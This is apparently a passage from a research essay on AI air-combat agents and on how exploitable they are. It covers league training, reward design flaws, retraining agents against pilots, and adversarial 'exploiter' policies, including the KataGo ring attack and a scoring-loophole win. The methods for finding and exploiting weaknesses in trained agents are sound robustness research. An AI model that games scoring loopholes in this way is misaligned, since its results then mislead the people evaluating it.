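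PHANG-MAN first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, its individual flying policies and imitations of other competitors' agents, for a total of 30 opponents in addition to self-play. After PHANG-MAN had fought each of them 100 times, the software selected the difficult ones more often but kept each opponent's share of fights between 0.2% and 11.7%. The lower limit gave some protection against forgetting, since even the easiest opponent would appear about 100 times in 50,000 fights.

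The team compared successive versions over 100 fights against each of three opponents. The table gives wins and losses for some of these versions, and the remaining fights were draws.

| Version | Against version 1 | Against conservative shooter | Against aggressive shooter | Total wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58–18 | 49–42 | 50–45 | 52 |
| 6 | 56–21 | 53–28 | 60–25 | 95 |
| 7 | 54–20 | 60–29 | 67–21 | 111 |
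| 9b (entered) | 64–15 | 62–26 | 65–16 | 134 |
| 10 | 58–15 | 38–26 | 54–18 | 91 |
| 11b | 61–14 | 61–18 | 62–26 | 126 |

If the fights were independent, chance would give each total a standard deviation of about 15. The improvement from version 1 to version 9b is much too large to be luck, but 9b's lead over 11b could be. Among these versions, version 7 was the first to combine all three flying policies. Version 10 lacked the selector's penalties for pointing away from the opponent and flying low, and it did worse, especially against the conservative shooter.

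Version 1 beat a copy of itself by 58 to 18, although the two sides swapped starting positions and identical agents should come out about even. Something besides the policy must have differed between them, so that column is more useful for comparing versions than for judging how good each one was.

The team chose the three opponents because they resembled earlier versions of competitors' agents. None was an adequate substitute for Falco as it was in August 2020, and Lockheed's success in these tests did not predict its 16–4 defeat in the final.

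### What PHANG-MAN couldn't learn

The simulator supplied each aircraft's health, but Lockheed's team gave the policies neither aircraft's health as an input and left the opponent's health out of the rewards. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that omitting the opponent's health trained the agent to give away near victories. Less than a tenth of a second of damage at 1,500 feet would destroy an opponent with a twentieth of its health left, yet PHANG-MAN was not trained to press the attack any harder than against an undamaged one. More training opponents could not have solved this, because the policy had no way to distinguish a nearly beaten opponent from an undamaged one.

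The team attributed PHANG-MAN's habit of breaking off inside 800 feet to training with ten times the normal health. The published rewards suggest a second explanation. The table compares the simulator's damage rate with the selector's reward for having the opponent in its sights and its penalty for being in the opponent's sights.

| Distance (ft) | Damage per second | Reward for hitting | Penalty for being hit |
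|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 900 | 0.84 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 600 | 0.96 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

Below 1,000 feet, the reward for hitting fell towards zero just as hits became most damaging, while the penalty for being hit stayed the same. Staying in a head-on pass at 800 feet, where both aircraft were doing equal damage, therefore offered the agent almost no reward and risked a large penalty. The rewards for the three flying policies faded in the same way. Breaking off suited these rewards but was a mistake in the match. Again, a more varied league would not have helped much, since the same rewards would have applied against every opponent.

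Rounding errors of about one part in a million could also reverse PHANG-MAN's results. No pilot can repeat a maneuver that precisely, so a counter that beats such an agent once might not work again. To be useful, it has to work across a range of similar situations.

### The organisers' self-play agent

DeMay and colleagues describe the practice opponents of increasing difficulty that the Applied Physics Laboratory gave the teams. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile, and "Rosie" made small changes of altitude and speed at set times. "BUD FSM" recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response. Such an agent might, for instance, slow down sharply when an opponent closed in from behind, to make the opponent overshoot. The most advanced, AlphaMav0, learned through self-play without human input.

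The laboratory's self-play system, called the Coliseum, kept a pool of frozen earlier versions. Each time a new version did well enough to join the pool, the system could also move training one step closer to the full task, which reduced the need for extra rewards along the way.

The Coliseum estimated each agent's skill with Elo ratings so that it could favour stronger opponents, whereas AlphaStar's method selected opponents by their results against the agent in training. Suppose an old version loses to nearly everyone but beats the newest version 60% of the time. The Coliseum will seldom select it because its rating is low, but AlphaStar's method would select it often. A single rating can't represent a cycle in which a generally weak agent beats a strong one, and such an agent is the kind of opponent that would reveal a specific weakness.

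### Training against more varied opponents since 2025

Newer air-combat systems also build up from easy opponents to varied ones. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains its flying policies in four levels. They first face an aircraft that heads for random points, then one that targets the agent and fires its cannon. The third level is self-play, and in the fourth, opponents use a randomly chosen policy from the self-play stage. The commander, which chooses between the flying policies, trains against opponents that use three of these policies in fixed proportions of 40%, 40% and 20%. It can become skilled against that mix without learning to handle an opponent that changes the proportions.

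Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also use league-based self-play, but their simulated aircraft stay at a constant altitude, so the training can neither produce nor correct a tendency to crash near the ground. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) studies teams fighting beyond visual range. Its opponent pool starts with a rule-based expert, and its training method periodically creates a batch of modified policies and tests each one against an opponent from the pool. This allows the method to explore behaviour that ordinary training might not reach.

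Training against more opponents won't prepare an agent for missing information. The X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that AI agents have flown in real air-to-air engagements, receives data about its adversary directly instead of through sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) notes that the X-62A does not yet deal with non-cooperative adversaries. A policy that has always been given its opponent's exact position may have weaknesses that no fight with complete information would reveal.

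Drone and racing researchers have published more about how to choose opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that agents waste time if they sample all past versions equally, because many are too weak or too strong to learn from. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of opponents from about 55 saved versions of the learning agent and the rest from a fixed, varied league. Among the saved versions, the newest is about 37 times as likely to be chosen as the oldest. An agent's own versions tend to behave alike, so the fixed league supplies situations that self-play misses.

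In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), drones that trained against a population of opponents did better on average against three families of learned opponents than drones that trained against a single opponent. But no way of sampling the population was best against every opponent. Sampling equally worked better against evaders that followed set paths, while favouring difficult opponents worked better against one type of evader that reacted to the pursuer. For their remaining experiments, the researchers combined 70% equal sampling with 30% sampling weighted towards difficult opponents.

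Training against only the latest opponent can leave an agent vulnerable to simple behaviour. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones sometimes failed or crashed when their opponents flew erratically or just hovered. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) measured a similar failure in a simple competitive game. After 8,000 training episodes, an agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. By episode 12,000 it won only 21.6%, because it and its training partner had specialised in countering each other. Its win rate against that partner had stayed near 50% throughout.

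That was plain self-play in a small game, but league training doesn't necessarily prevent such weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the highest-rated agents from several training methods in a two-player game, froze them and trained a new PPO agent to beat each one. The exploiter beat the league-trained agent about 94% of the time, whichever side it played. If the sides were evenly matched, the league-trained agent's exploitability was at least 0.44 by the definition used earlier. The study still concludes that league training can make policies more robust than training without a second learning player. Its exploiter could also practise until it stopped improving against the frozen agent, whereas Banger had five fights.

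## Opponents that are retrained between fights

The rules of the 2020 final kept Falco from learning between fights, but outside competitions, developers usually keep changing their agents. A pilot may then face a different version of the agent in each fight, which makes it harder to tell whether a win or a longer fight means the pilot has improved.

### From a recorded fight to a new version

Retraining begins with a log of a fight, including both aircraft's positions, speeds and control inputs. One log is far too little to train on. Falco issues ten commands a second, so a five-minute fight yields 3,000 examples, while its training used at least 4 billion. The log is more useful for deciding what the agent should practise.

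After a fight, developers can retrain the agent by starting new practice fights from the positions where it got into trouble. They can also train a second network to imitate the pilot and have the agent fight that network, much as Lockheed Martin's team trained its agent against imitations of rival agents. Both methods push the agent to find a counter to the pilot's tactic. Developers can instead reward the agent for flying as the pilot did, which teaches it to copy the tactic.

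The developers then test the new version and decide whether to use it. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes this step in Have Remy, a project in which agents learned to evade missiles. The agents trained in varied simulations, and only the top-performing configurations flew the X-62A, the Air Force's modified F-16.

Picking the version that wins the most test fights makes it look better than it is. Suppose developers produce ten equally good versions, each with a 50% chance of winning a test fight, and give each one 100 fights. The best of the ten will win about 58 on average, purely by luck. If that version then wins only half its fights against a pilot, the pilot may seem to have found a weakness that the tests missed.

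### How long retraining takes

A pilot can change tactics in the few minutes between two fights. The time an agent needs depends mostly on where it will fly.

| Who changed | What changed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Banger | Announced a new plan before the fifth fight | Minutes |
| Fang Guoyu's simulated opponent (2021) | Used the tactic that had just beaten it | By the next session |
| Heron's agent (2020) | Became significantly more capable, according to Darcey | About four months |
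| X-62A agents (2026) | Went through integration and ground testing | Three months |

The computing needed for retraining can be quick. If Falco took 4 billion steps in five weeks, as Overt Defense's interviewer said, it averaged about 114 million a day. Twelve hours at that rate would be enough for 95,000 one-minute fights, so a simulated opponent could train against a pilot's new tactic overnight and fight the pilot again the next morning.

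Checking a retrained agent takes longer than retraining it, especially if it will fly a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes three months as fast for integrating and ground-testing new agents on the X-62A. Real aircraft need more careful checks because a bad version could kill someone, whereas in a simulator it would waste a training session.

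A long delay also makes the logs less useful. If a pilot's habits change over three months, the new version will have trained against outdated habits. The pilot's notes on the old version may likewise not apply to the new one.

### What can go wrong

An agent retrained on one pilot's fights can overfit to that pilot. In the earlier example with a head-on pass and a turning fight, the optimal agent wins 75.6% of its fights whether or not the pilot accepts the merge. Suppose its developers retrain it on logs from a pilot who always avoids the merge, until it always chooses the turning fight. Its win rate rises to 80% against that pilot but falls to 70% against a pilot who accepts the merge. If the developers test the new version only against the first pilot, they will see the gain of 4.4 percentage points and miss the loss of 5.6.

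Retraining can also make an agent forget what it has learned. Its neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so an update that improves one response can worsen another. If none of the new practice fights requires the older response, training won't correct the damage. Developers can reduce this risk by continuing to include old opponents in practice fights, as league training does.

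Without those old opponents, a pilot and an agent can keep adapting to each other and end up cycling through the same tactics. The next table uses the same invented win rates and assumes that the two sides take turns switching entirely to whatever works best against the other's latest choice.

| Latest change | Agent's choice | Pilot's choice | Pilot's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Head-on pass | Accepts the merge | 5% |
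| Pilot adapts | Head-on pass | Avoids the merge | 40% |
| Developers retrain the agent | Turning fight | Avoids the merge | 20% |
| Pilot adapts | Turning fight | Accepts the merge | 30% |
| Developers retrain the agent | Head-on pass | Accepts the merge | 5% |

Each change helps the side that makes it, but after four changes the pilot and the AI are both back where they started. Watching only the first change would suggest that the pilot had figured out the AI, while watching only the last would suggest that the AI had become nearly unbeatable.

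Retraining also makes earlier test results unreliable, because they come from a previous version of the agent. If Heron's tests had shown that its agent no longer crashed near the ground, and Heron had then retrained it, the company would have had to repeat the tests or at least argue that the update had not affected low flying.

Repeating tests takes much longer against people than against other programs. Suppose an agent used to beat a certain tactic 80% of the time and now beats it 70%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 110 fights to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The Navy pilot who fought NASA's program in 1973 flew 15 fights in a day. At that pace, testing one version of the agent against one tactic would take more than a week.

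An agent's behaviour can change even when its policy doesn't. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) describes tests of enhanced safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Under such rules, an agent that used to dive close to a limit might have to pull out earlier. A pilot fighting it would notice the change and might wrongly conclude that someone had retrained the agent.

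### Fang Guoyu and the opponent that copied him

The best-known account of a pilot facing an opponent that learns between fights comes from China. On 12 June 2021 the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese military, described simulator training in an air force brigade under the Central Theater Command. Two days later the state-run Global Times published an English version, *PLA deploys AI in mock warplane battles, 'trains both pilots and AIs'* (Liu, 2021).

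Fang Guoyu, a group leader in the brigade, had won an earlier air combat contest. In early summer an AI-controlled aircraft shot him down in a simulator that the brigade had developed with research institutes. The AI had shot him down before, and it had also beaten other top pilots over the years.

Fang said the AI was not difficult to beat at first but improved by studying the data from each engagement. Business Insider's *China says its fighter pilots are battling AI aircraft in simulated dogfights* quotes him telling the PLA Daily, "The move with which you defeated it today will be in its hands tomorrow." In one session, he narrowly beat the AI with a tactic he had thought hard about. In the next session, it used the same tactic and defeated him.

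Accounts differ on how the story ended. Tate, in *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, writes that Fang ultimately could not defeat the machine. Liu says only that Fang lost after an earlier win. Hankyung's *中, 전투기 모의훈련에 AI 활용…"조종사도 이길 만큼 우수*, a Korean report based on the state news agency Xinhua, reports Fang as saying that he lost narrowly. One would expect a narrow win and a narrow loss from two well-matched sides, so these results don't support Tate's stronger claim.

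None of the accounts gives the number of fights, the score or the dates of the sessions. Tate adds that the PLA Daily left out the type of combat, though the context suggests close-range maneuvering with cannons or short-range missiles. The missing counts matter because a win followed by a loss is common by chance alone. If two equal opponents who never learn fight ten times, a given side will have at least one win immediately followed by a loss about 99% of the time. The exceptions are the 11 of 1,024 possible sequences in which all of that side's losses come before all of its wins.

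The copied tactic is therefore the more informative part of the story, but it depends on Fang's judgement that the two tactics were the same. A capable agent would already be able to fly most basic fighter maneuvers, and it might have flown this one before without Fang noticing.

If the agent did learn the tactic from Fang, the reports don't explain how. The developers may have retrained a neural network on the log, and twelve hours of computing could have been enough for that. Or they may have added the maneuver to a list of rules or to a library that the agent searched. A remark from 2026 makes a rule-based system slightly more plausible. In Global Times' *PLA Air Force pilots fly virtual fighters, join real-world counterparts in training*, the military affairs expert Zhang Junshe says that data from a newer training system could help AI pilots evolve from "rule-driven to data-driven models".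 But Zhang was speaking generally, five years later, and not about the brigade's simulator.

Copying a tactic is also different from learning to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who loses to paper and switches to paper will only draw against an opponent who plays it again. If Fang repeated his winning tactic in the next session, the fight was probably roughly even, and the agent's more precise flying may have decided it. If he tried something else, he lost because he couldn't counter his own tactic. The reports don't describe how Fang flew in the fight he lost, so it is unclear whether the agent could counter the tactic or only perform it.

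The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* cautions that everything known about the training comes from state-controlled media, and that it is unclear how widely the air force uses it. The magazine also finds it interesting that those outlets chose to show a top pilot losing. The brigade helped to build the simulator, and a champion's defeat makes the simulator look good, so the publicity is not clearly a sign of candour, even though armies rarely advertise the defeats of their best people. Fang and the brigade's commander, Du Jianfeng, were praising their own unit's work.

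The PLA Daily also presented the copying as good for pilots, because it forces them to keep inventing new tactics. Those tactics may not work against people. Guy Snodgrass, a former instructor at the US Navy's TOPGUN school, told Business Insider that if the simulated opponent isn't realistic, "you're really just training human operators to fight AI". Retraining the agent on the pilots' own fights could increase this risk, which is called negative training. A pilot and an agent that keep adjusting to each other may both get better at a style of fighting that nobody else uses, as the agents in *Territory Paint Wars* did.

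According to *PLA Air Force marks 76th anniversary with more advanced, intelligent equipment* (2025), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, one AI opponent absorbs the strengths of all the pilots in a brigade and gradually becomes an "all-around" adversary. Ma Xiao, a pilot in that brigade who had flown five types of fighter, called it very aggressive and said it never made mistakes. The article credits the system with remarkable progress in the pilots' flying, but it gives no results to support this and doesn't say whether Ma did better over successive fights.

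Training an opponent on fights with a whole brigade would also make it harder to see how each pilot adapts. Suppose 30 pilots each fight the agent once a week, and each new version trains on all 30 logs. A pilot who returns after a week meets a version changed mostly by the other 29 pilots' fights. If the pilot's old tactic fails, the agent may have learned to counter it from someone else's fight.

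### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

The United States moved from simulators to real aircraft in the Air Combat Evolution programme, which DARPA ran with the Air Force. Engineers installed AI agents in the X-62A, and in less than a year it was dogfighting a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, dates the first of these fights to 2023 and reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

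The changes average nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight, but this is a poor measure of how much the opponent changed from a pilot's point of view. Retraining changes a policy's parameters, so a completely retrained agent might need no new code. Engineers could also rewrite thousands of lines that monitor the aircraft's safety without changing how the agent flies in a normal fight. To tell whether a pilot met the same opponent twice, we would need to know which policy flew on each flight and what limits it flew under.

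The Air Force did not report who won. Kohler describes the programme's success in terms of safety. Pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said treating the project as a dogfighting contest "misses the point", because the project used dogfighting to learn how to test AI in the air.

Kohler also does not describe how the F-16 pilots flew or whether they changed tactics. Even a full list of results would have been hard to interpret, because the fights became more demanding as the programme went on. The team began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones, and then had the two aircraft approach nose to nose. A pilot who did worse in the later flights might have faced a better agent or a harder starting position.

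Safety limits also removed some of what Banger had to deal with. In the nose-to-nose fights the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is presumably their closing speed. That is 1,760 feet per second. Under the AlphaDogfight scoring, an aircraft with perfect aim that broke off at 2,000 feet would do

$$\frac{1}{1760}\int_{2000}^{3000}\frac{3000-d}{2500}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{200}{1760} \approx 0.11$$

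of damage in a pass, compared with 0.71 if it kept firing until 500 feet. An agent as accurate as Falco would have got less than a sixth of the benefit from its favourite attack. A pilot who had learned to survive Falco's first pass would have had much less use for that lesson here.

These flights were part of a larger cycle of testing. In a later version of the announcement, Kohler quotes Chris Ristich of the Air Force Research Laboratory describing a digital test environment, the X-62A for rapidly exploring new AI behaviours, and uncrewed aircraft for final validation. Frequent changes to the AI help with this testing but make it harder to study pilots, since each new behaviour interrupts the series of comparable fights.

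### The Gripen flights and the tests of 2026

Sweden's Saab reported three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025 in which Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, maneuvered a Gripen E fighter. The flights were exercises in combat beyond visual range, which is fought with radar and long-range missiles. Centaur faced a real aircraft, a crewed Gripen D, only on the third flight. A single flight gave the Gripen D's pilot little chance to learn the agent's habits and could not show whether any learning lasted.

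In 2026, flight tests have extended to live sensors and ordinary fighters. Lockheed Martin reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight X-62A flights, using an infrared sensor to locate the target. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16 converted from the regular fleet. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026), mock dogfights within visual range have become routine for AI systems, and combat beyond visual range is the next goal.

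An intercept tests whether an agent can reach a good position, not whether it can fight a pilot who is trying to beat it. The converted F-16s may be more useful for studying adaptation. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that the pilot can switch between human and AI control, and that DARPA plans to run multiple agents through live-flight scenarios. A pilot could fight one agent repeatedly and then a different agent in an identical aircraft, so that the opponent's decisions would change but its handling would not.

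### When both sides change

A pilot's results against successive versions reflect changes in both the pilot and the AI. In a hypothetical example, a pilot wins 50% of fights against version 1 in January and 40% against version 2 in June. The pilot may not have got worse, because version 2 may be harder to beat. If the developers have kept a copy of version 1, the pilot can fight it again in June to compare results against the same opponent.

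| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in January | 50% | Not yet built |
| Pilot in June | 70% | 40% |

The pilot improved by 20 percentage points against an opponent that stayed the same (first column). Version 2 is 30 points harder for this pilot than version 1 (bottom row). The pilot got better, but the agent improved more, and neither side's results in ordinary training would have shown this.

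The 20 points could still be familiarisation or opponent-specific adaptation. The drop to 40% doesn't settle which, because version 2 may also be stronger in general. Testing both versions on a second group of pilots, who have fought neither, would help. If they find the two equally hard, the first pilot's extra trouble with version 2 probably comes from the developers removing some of the AI's habits, or from training that targeted this pilot.

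A saved copy of the version Fang narrowly beat would have let his brigade test whether his winning tactic exploited a real weakness. Eight or nine wins in ten more fights with the same tactic would have shown that it did, while about five would have meant that the first win may have been luck. Fang could then have flown the tactic ten times against the next version to see whether that version could counter it. Without such fights, his account supports the narrower conclusion that a pilot shouldn't expect a surprise to work twice against an opponent whose developers can study the recording.

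The X-62A programme can better answer the question, since test flights normally produce detailed recordings. The Air Force would need to match each fight to the exact policy and safety limits in use that day, then find repeat fights between the same pilot and the same version. There may be very few, given 21 flights and software that kept changing.

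## Tests that would show whether an agent can be exploited

Developers have two practical ways to look for a weakness in a frozen agent. They can train a second program to beat it, or they can have pilots fight it many times and then swap in a different agent without telling the pilots. A program can fly far more fights than a person could, but it may find weaknesses that no person could use. The experiment with pilots measures what people learn, but it takes days of simulator time.

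### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

An agent with fixed parameters responds to its opponent by an unchanging rule, so it is in effect part of the simulator. Timbers and colleagues point out that this turns a two-player contest into a single-agent problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. Developers train a second agent, an exploiter like those in AlphaStar's league, and reward it only for beating the frozen agent.

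After training, the developers run new fights between the two. If the exploiter's average score is $f$, the frozen agent can't guarantee itself more than $1-f$, so its exploitability is at least

$$v - (1 - f),$$

where $v$ is the value of the game. With identical aircraft and fair starting positions, $v$ is 0.5, and an exploiter that wins 80% of its fights shows an exploitability of at least 0.30. The true figure may be higher, because a better exploiter might exist. The estimate also needs enough test fights. An exploiter that wins 60 out of 100 has probably found something, but its long-run win rate could be as low as 52%, which would show an exploitability of only 0.02.

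Timbers and colleagues tried the method on two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, for which they could also calculate the most an exploiter could win. Exploiters built on neural networks won between 86% and 97% of that amount. Ordinary matches are a poor substitute for this test. In Leduc poker, an almost optimal program beat a badly flawed one but won only 30% of what was available, because optimal play isn't tailored to an opponent's mistakes. The AlphaDogfight results that DeMay and colleagues report have the same limitation, because Falco apparently never faced an opponent that had trained against its final version.

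Failing to train a winning exploiter is much weaker evidence about an agent than succeeding, because the failure may lie in the exploiter's training. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess agent by self-play and found that an exploiter could beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. They think the exploiter never happened to win against the later versions, so it had nothing to learn from. Yet the agent was beatable, since even when it searched ahead it couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5.

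A dogfight exploiter could get stuck in the same way if the frozen agent shot it down on the first pass every time. One remedy is to train the exploiter against early, weak versions of the agent and introduce later versions as the exploiter improves.

### The attacks on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the best-known use of this method. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The exploiter played frozen copies of the Go program KataGo, starting with early versions and moving on to later ones that searched further ahead. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

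The first exploiter won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter had used a similar scoring loophole to get wins that human players would not have counted. A dogfight exploiter might likewise win through a quirk of the simulator, so developers should watch the recordings as well as count the wins.

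The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the exploiter lost every game. They repeated the training and got a different attack. The new exploiter got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This exploiter won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. If each side plays black half the time, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5. Deeper search lowered the exploiter's win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

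A person could repeat the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the exploiter's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on a public Go server, a version of KataGo. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none of them had found the weakness. The weakness was very hard to discover even though it was easy to use, so a pilot's failure to find a weakness in an agent is poor evidence that there isn't one.

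Without further training, the exploiter won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs, so most of its success depended on KataGo in particular. The human expert, who had learned the general idea of the trap, also beat Leela Zero.

### How well the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions like those in the ring attack. By May 2023, the old exploiter won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo searching only 32 steps per move. After more training against the protected versions, the exploiter won 47% of 400 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move.

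Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later versions of KataGo that had practised more of these positions, a version trained through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a new Go program built on a transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how newly trained exploiters did against each.

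| Defended program | Attack | Search steps per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick involving two "gift" stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
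| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 steps, and the separate attacker in the table won 4% at 4,096. A win rate below half gives no lower bound on exploitability by the formula above, but it still points to a specific weakness if the attacker otherwise plays poorly, as the original ring exploiter did.

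In the nine rounds, the defender quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time. All its training took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with 5,114 for the attackers. However, small variations on a known attack still worked. The ring attacks were so similar that a human player who could stop one could almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo did not generalise smoothly between them. If a dogfight agent has the same limitation, developers who retrain it on a pilot's winning tactic may find that a slightly different version still works.

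The nine rounds also show that a failed attack can make an agent look safe when it isn't. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, but the ninth attacker later beat all of those versions.

### Four days against OpenAI Five

OpenAI ran a public test of this kind from 18 to 21 April 2019, when anyone could play online against its agent OpenAI Five. The agent played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, and had just beaten the world champions 2–0. One purpose of the test was to look for exploits, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot*. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning, so every team played against the same version.

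The agent won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42. Packt Hub notes that the humans abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, so they won about 1% of the games they finished. Player.One reports that the first human win came after 459 games and that 22 teams won at least once.

The wins were very unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. ONE Esports adds that the ten wins were consecutive and came from consistently split-pushing, or attacking different parts of the map at once instead of fighting as a group. A team with a 1% chance in each game would practically never win ten in a row, and even a team with a 50% chance would do so only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

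This team had clearly found something that worked, but it may not have been a specific weakness in the agent. Split-pushing is also a normal tactic against human teams, and the team may simply have been very good. According to WIN.gg, the world champions had also tried to exploit the agent's weaknesses and had lost both games. If the champions could beat the team that won ten times, the two teams and the agent would form a cycle like the one between KataGo, its exploiter and human amateurs, which would be strong evidence of a specific weakness. The news reports don't mention a match between the two teams.

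The public played for a total of 10.7 years, including games played alongside the agent. GamesBeat compares this to about 12 minutes of the agent's self-play training. Individual players averaged two and a half hours, and one played for nearly 30 hours. A few teams found a reliable way to win within four days, with very little play by the standards of reinforcement learning, but nearly all the others did not.

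### Why flight may be different

No one appears to have published an exploiter test of a trained dogfight agent. The closest work uses scripted opponents. In *BVR Gym (2024)*, an agent learned to fight one rule-based aircraft with long-range missiles. At first the aircraft consistently shot the agent down, but after training the agent won more fights than it lost.

*Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* also trained an agent against one rule-based aircraft, then tested it from 400 random starts against eight variants of that opponent with different combinations of rules. The agent did well overall against all eight, but its results fell sharply in some conditions. The most important rule was the opponent's height protection, which presumably kept it from hitting the ground, and the paper concludes that the agent had learned to exploit this rule. NASA's AML had a similar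 weakness in dives.

Rule-based aircraft are easier to exploit than an agent like Falco, and the results from Go and Dota may not carry over to such an agent. A Go player can think before each move and place a stone exactly where the plan requires, while a pilot has fractions of a second to act and can't repeat a turn precisely. The ring attack in Go also takes dozens of moves to set up, and a pilot who needs half a minute to lure Falco into a bad position may be shot down first. The first human victory in Dota took 45 minutes, which gave the winning team time to develop its strategy.

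In other respects, Falco looks easier to exploit than KataGo. Search made KataGo harder to exploit, and without it the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 test games to the ring exploiter. Falco's developers don't mention using search. But Falco trained in a varied league, which Tseng and colleagues consider a promising defence, though they did not test it.

Simulated robots are a closer comparison to dogfighting because they also need continuous control. *Adversarial Policies (2019)* trained exploiters against agents that controlled simulated bodies in games such as sumo wrestling. The exploiters beat most of the agents reliably, often by adopting odd postures that made the other agent act badly. Against two agents, their win rates were only 62% and 45%, lower than those of ordinary opponents.

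An exploiter meant to find tactics for pilots should also have human limits. If it can aim as precisely as Falco and react within one step of the simulation, it may win in ways that no pilot could copy. Developers could delay its reactions by a quarter of a second, add errors to its aim and restrict its view to what the headset displays. If it still won, they could show pilots recordings of its wins and see whether they could win the same way, as the Go expert did.

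Searching for starting positions from which the agent fails would take less computing than training a new opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds (2025)* describes a method called MADRID that does this kind of search on a trained agent. For a dogfight agent, it could vary the starting altitudes, speeds and angles. Each failure would matter only if a pilot could bring about that position from a fair start.

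### Switching the opponent

Results from human players need a different kind of test, because a person who starts to win may have learned about the opponent or become better prepared. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, had studied KataGo for months before he played it three times in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he lost the first game and won the next two.

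Shin changed his opening after the loss. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he settled about a quarter of the board in the first 53 moves of the second game, which left KataGo fewer ways to complicate it. Simplifying the game is a good strategy against any opponent when a player starts with a large lead. But Shin also said that KataGo, in particular, doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Three games can't show whether he was using a generally sound strategy or exploiting that habit. Having him play another program of similar strength with the same head start would help distinguish the two.

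An experiment could deliberately switch pilots from one agent to another. It would need two agents, A and B, that are about equally hard to beat but have different habits, and a third, C, for practice. All three must use the same aircraft model and scoring. Half the pilots would begin with A and half with B.

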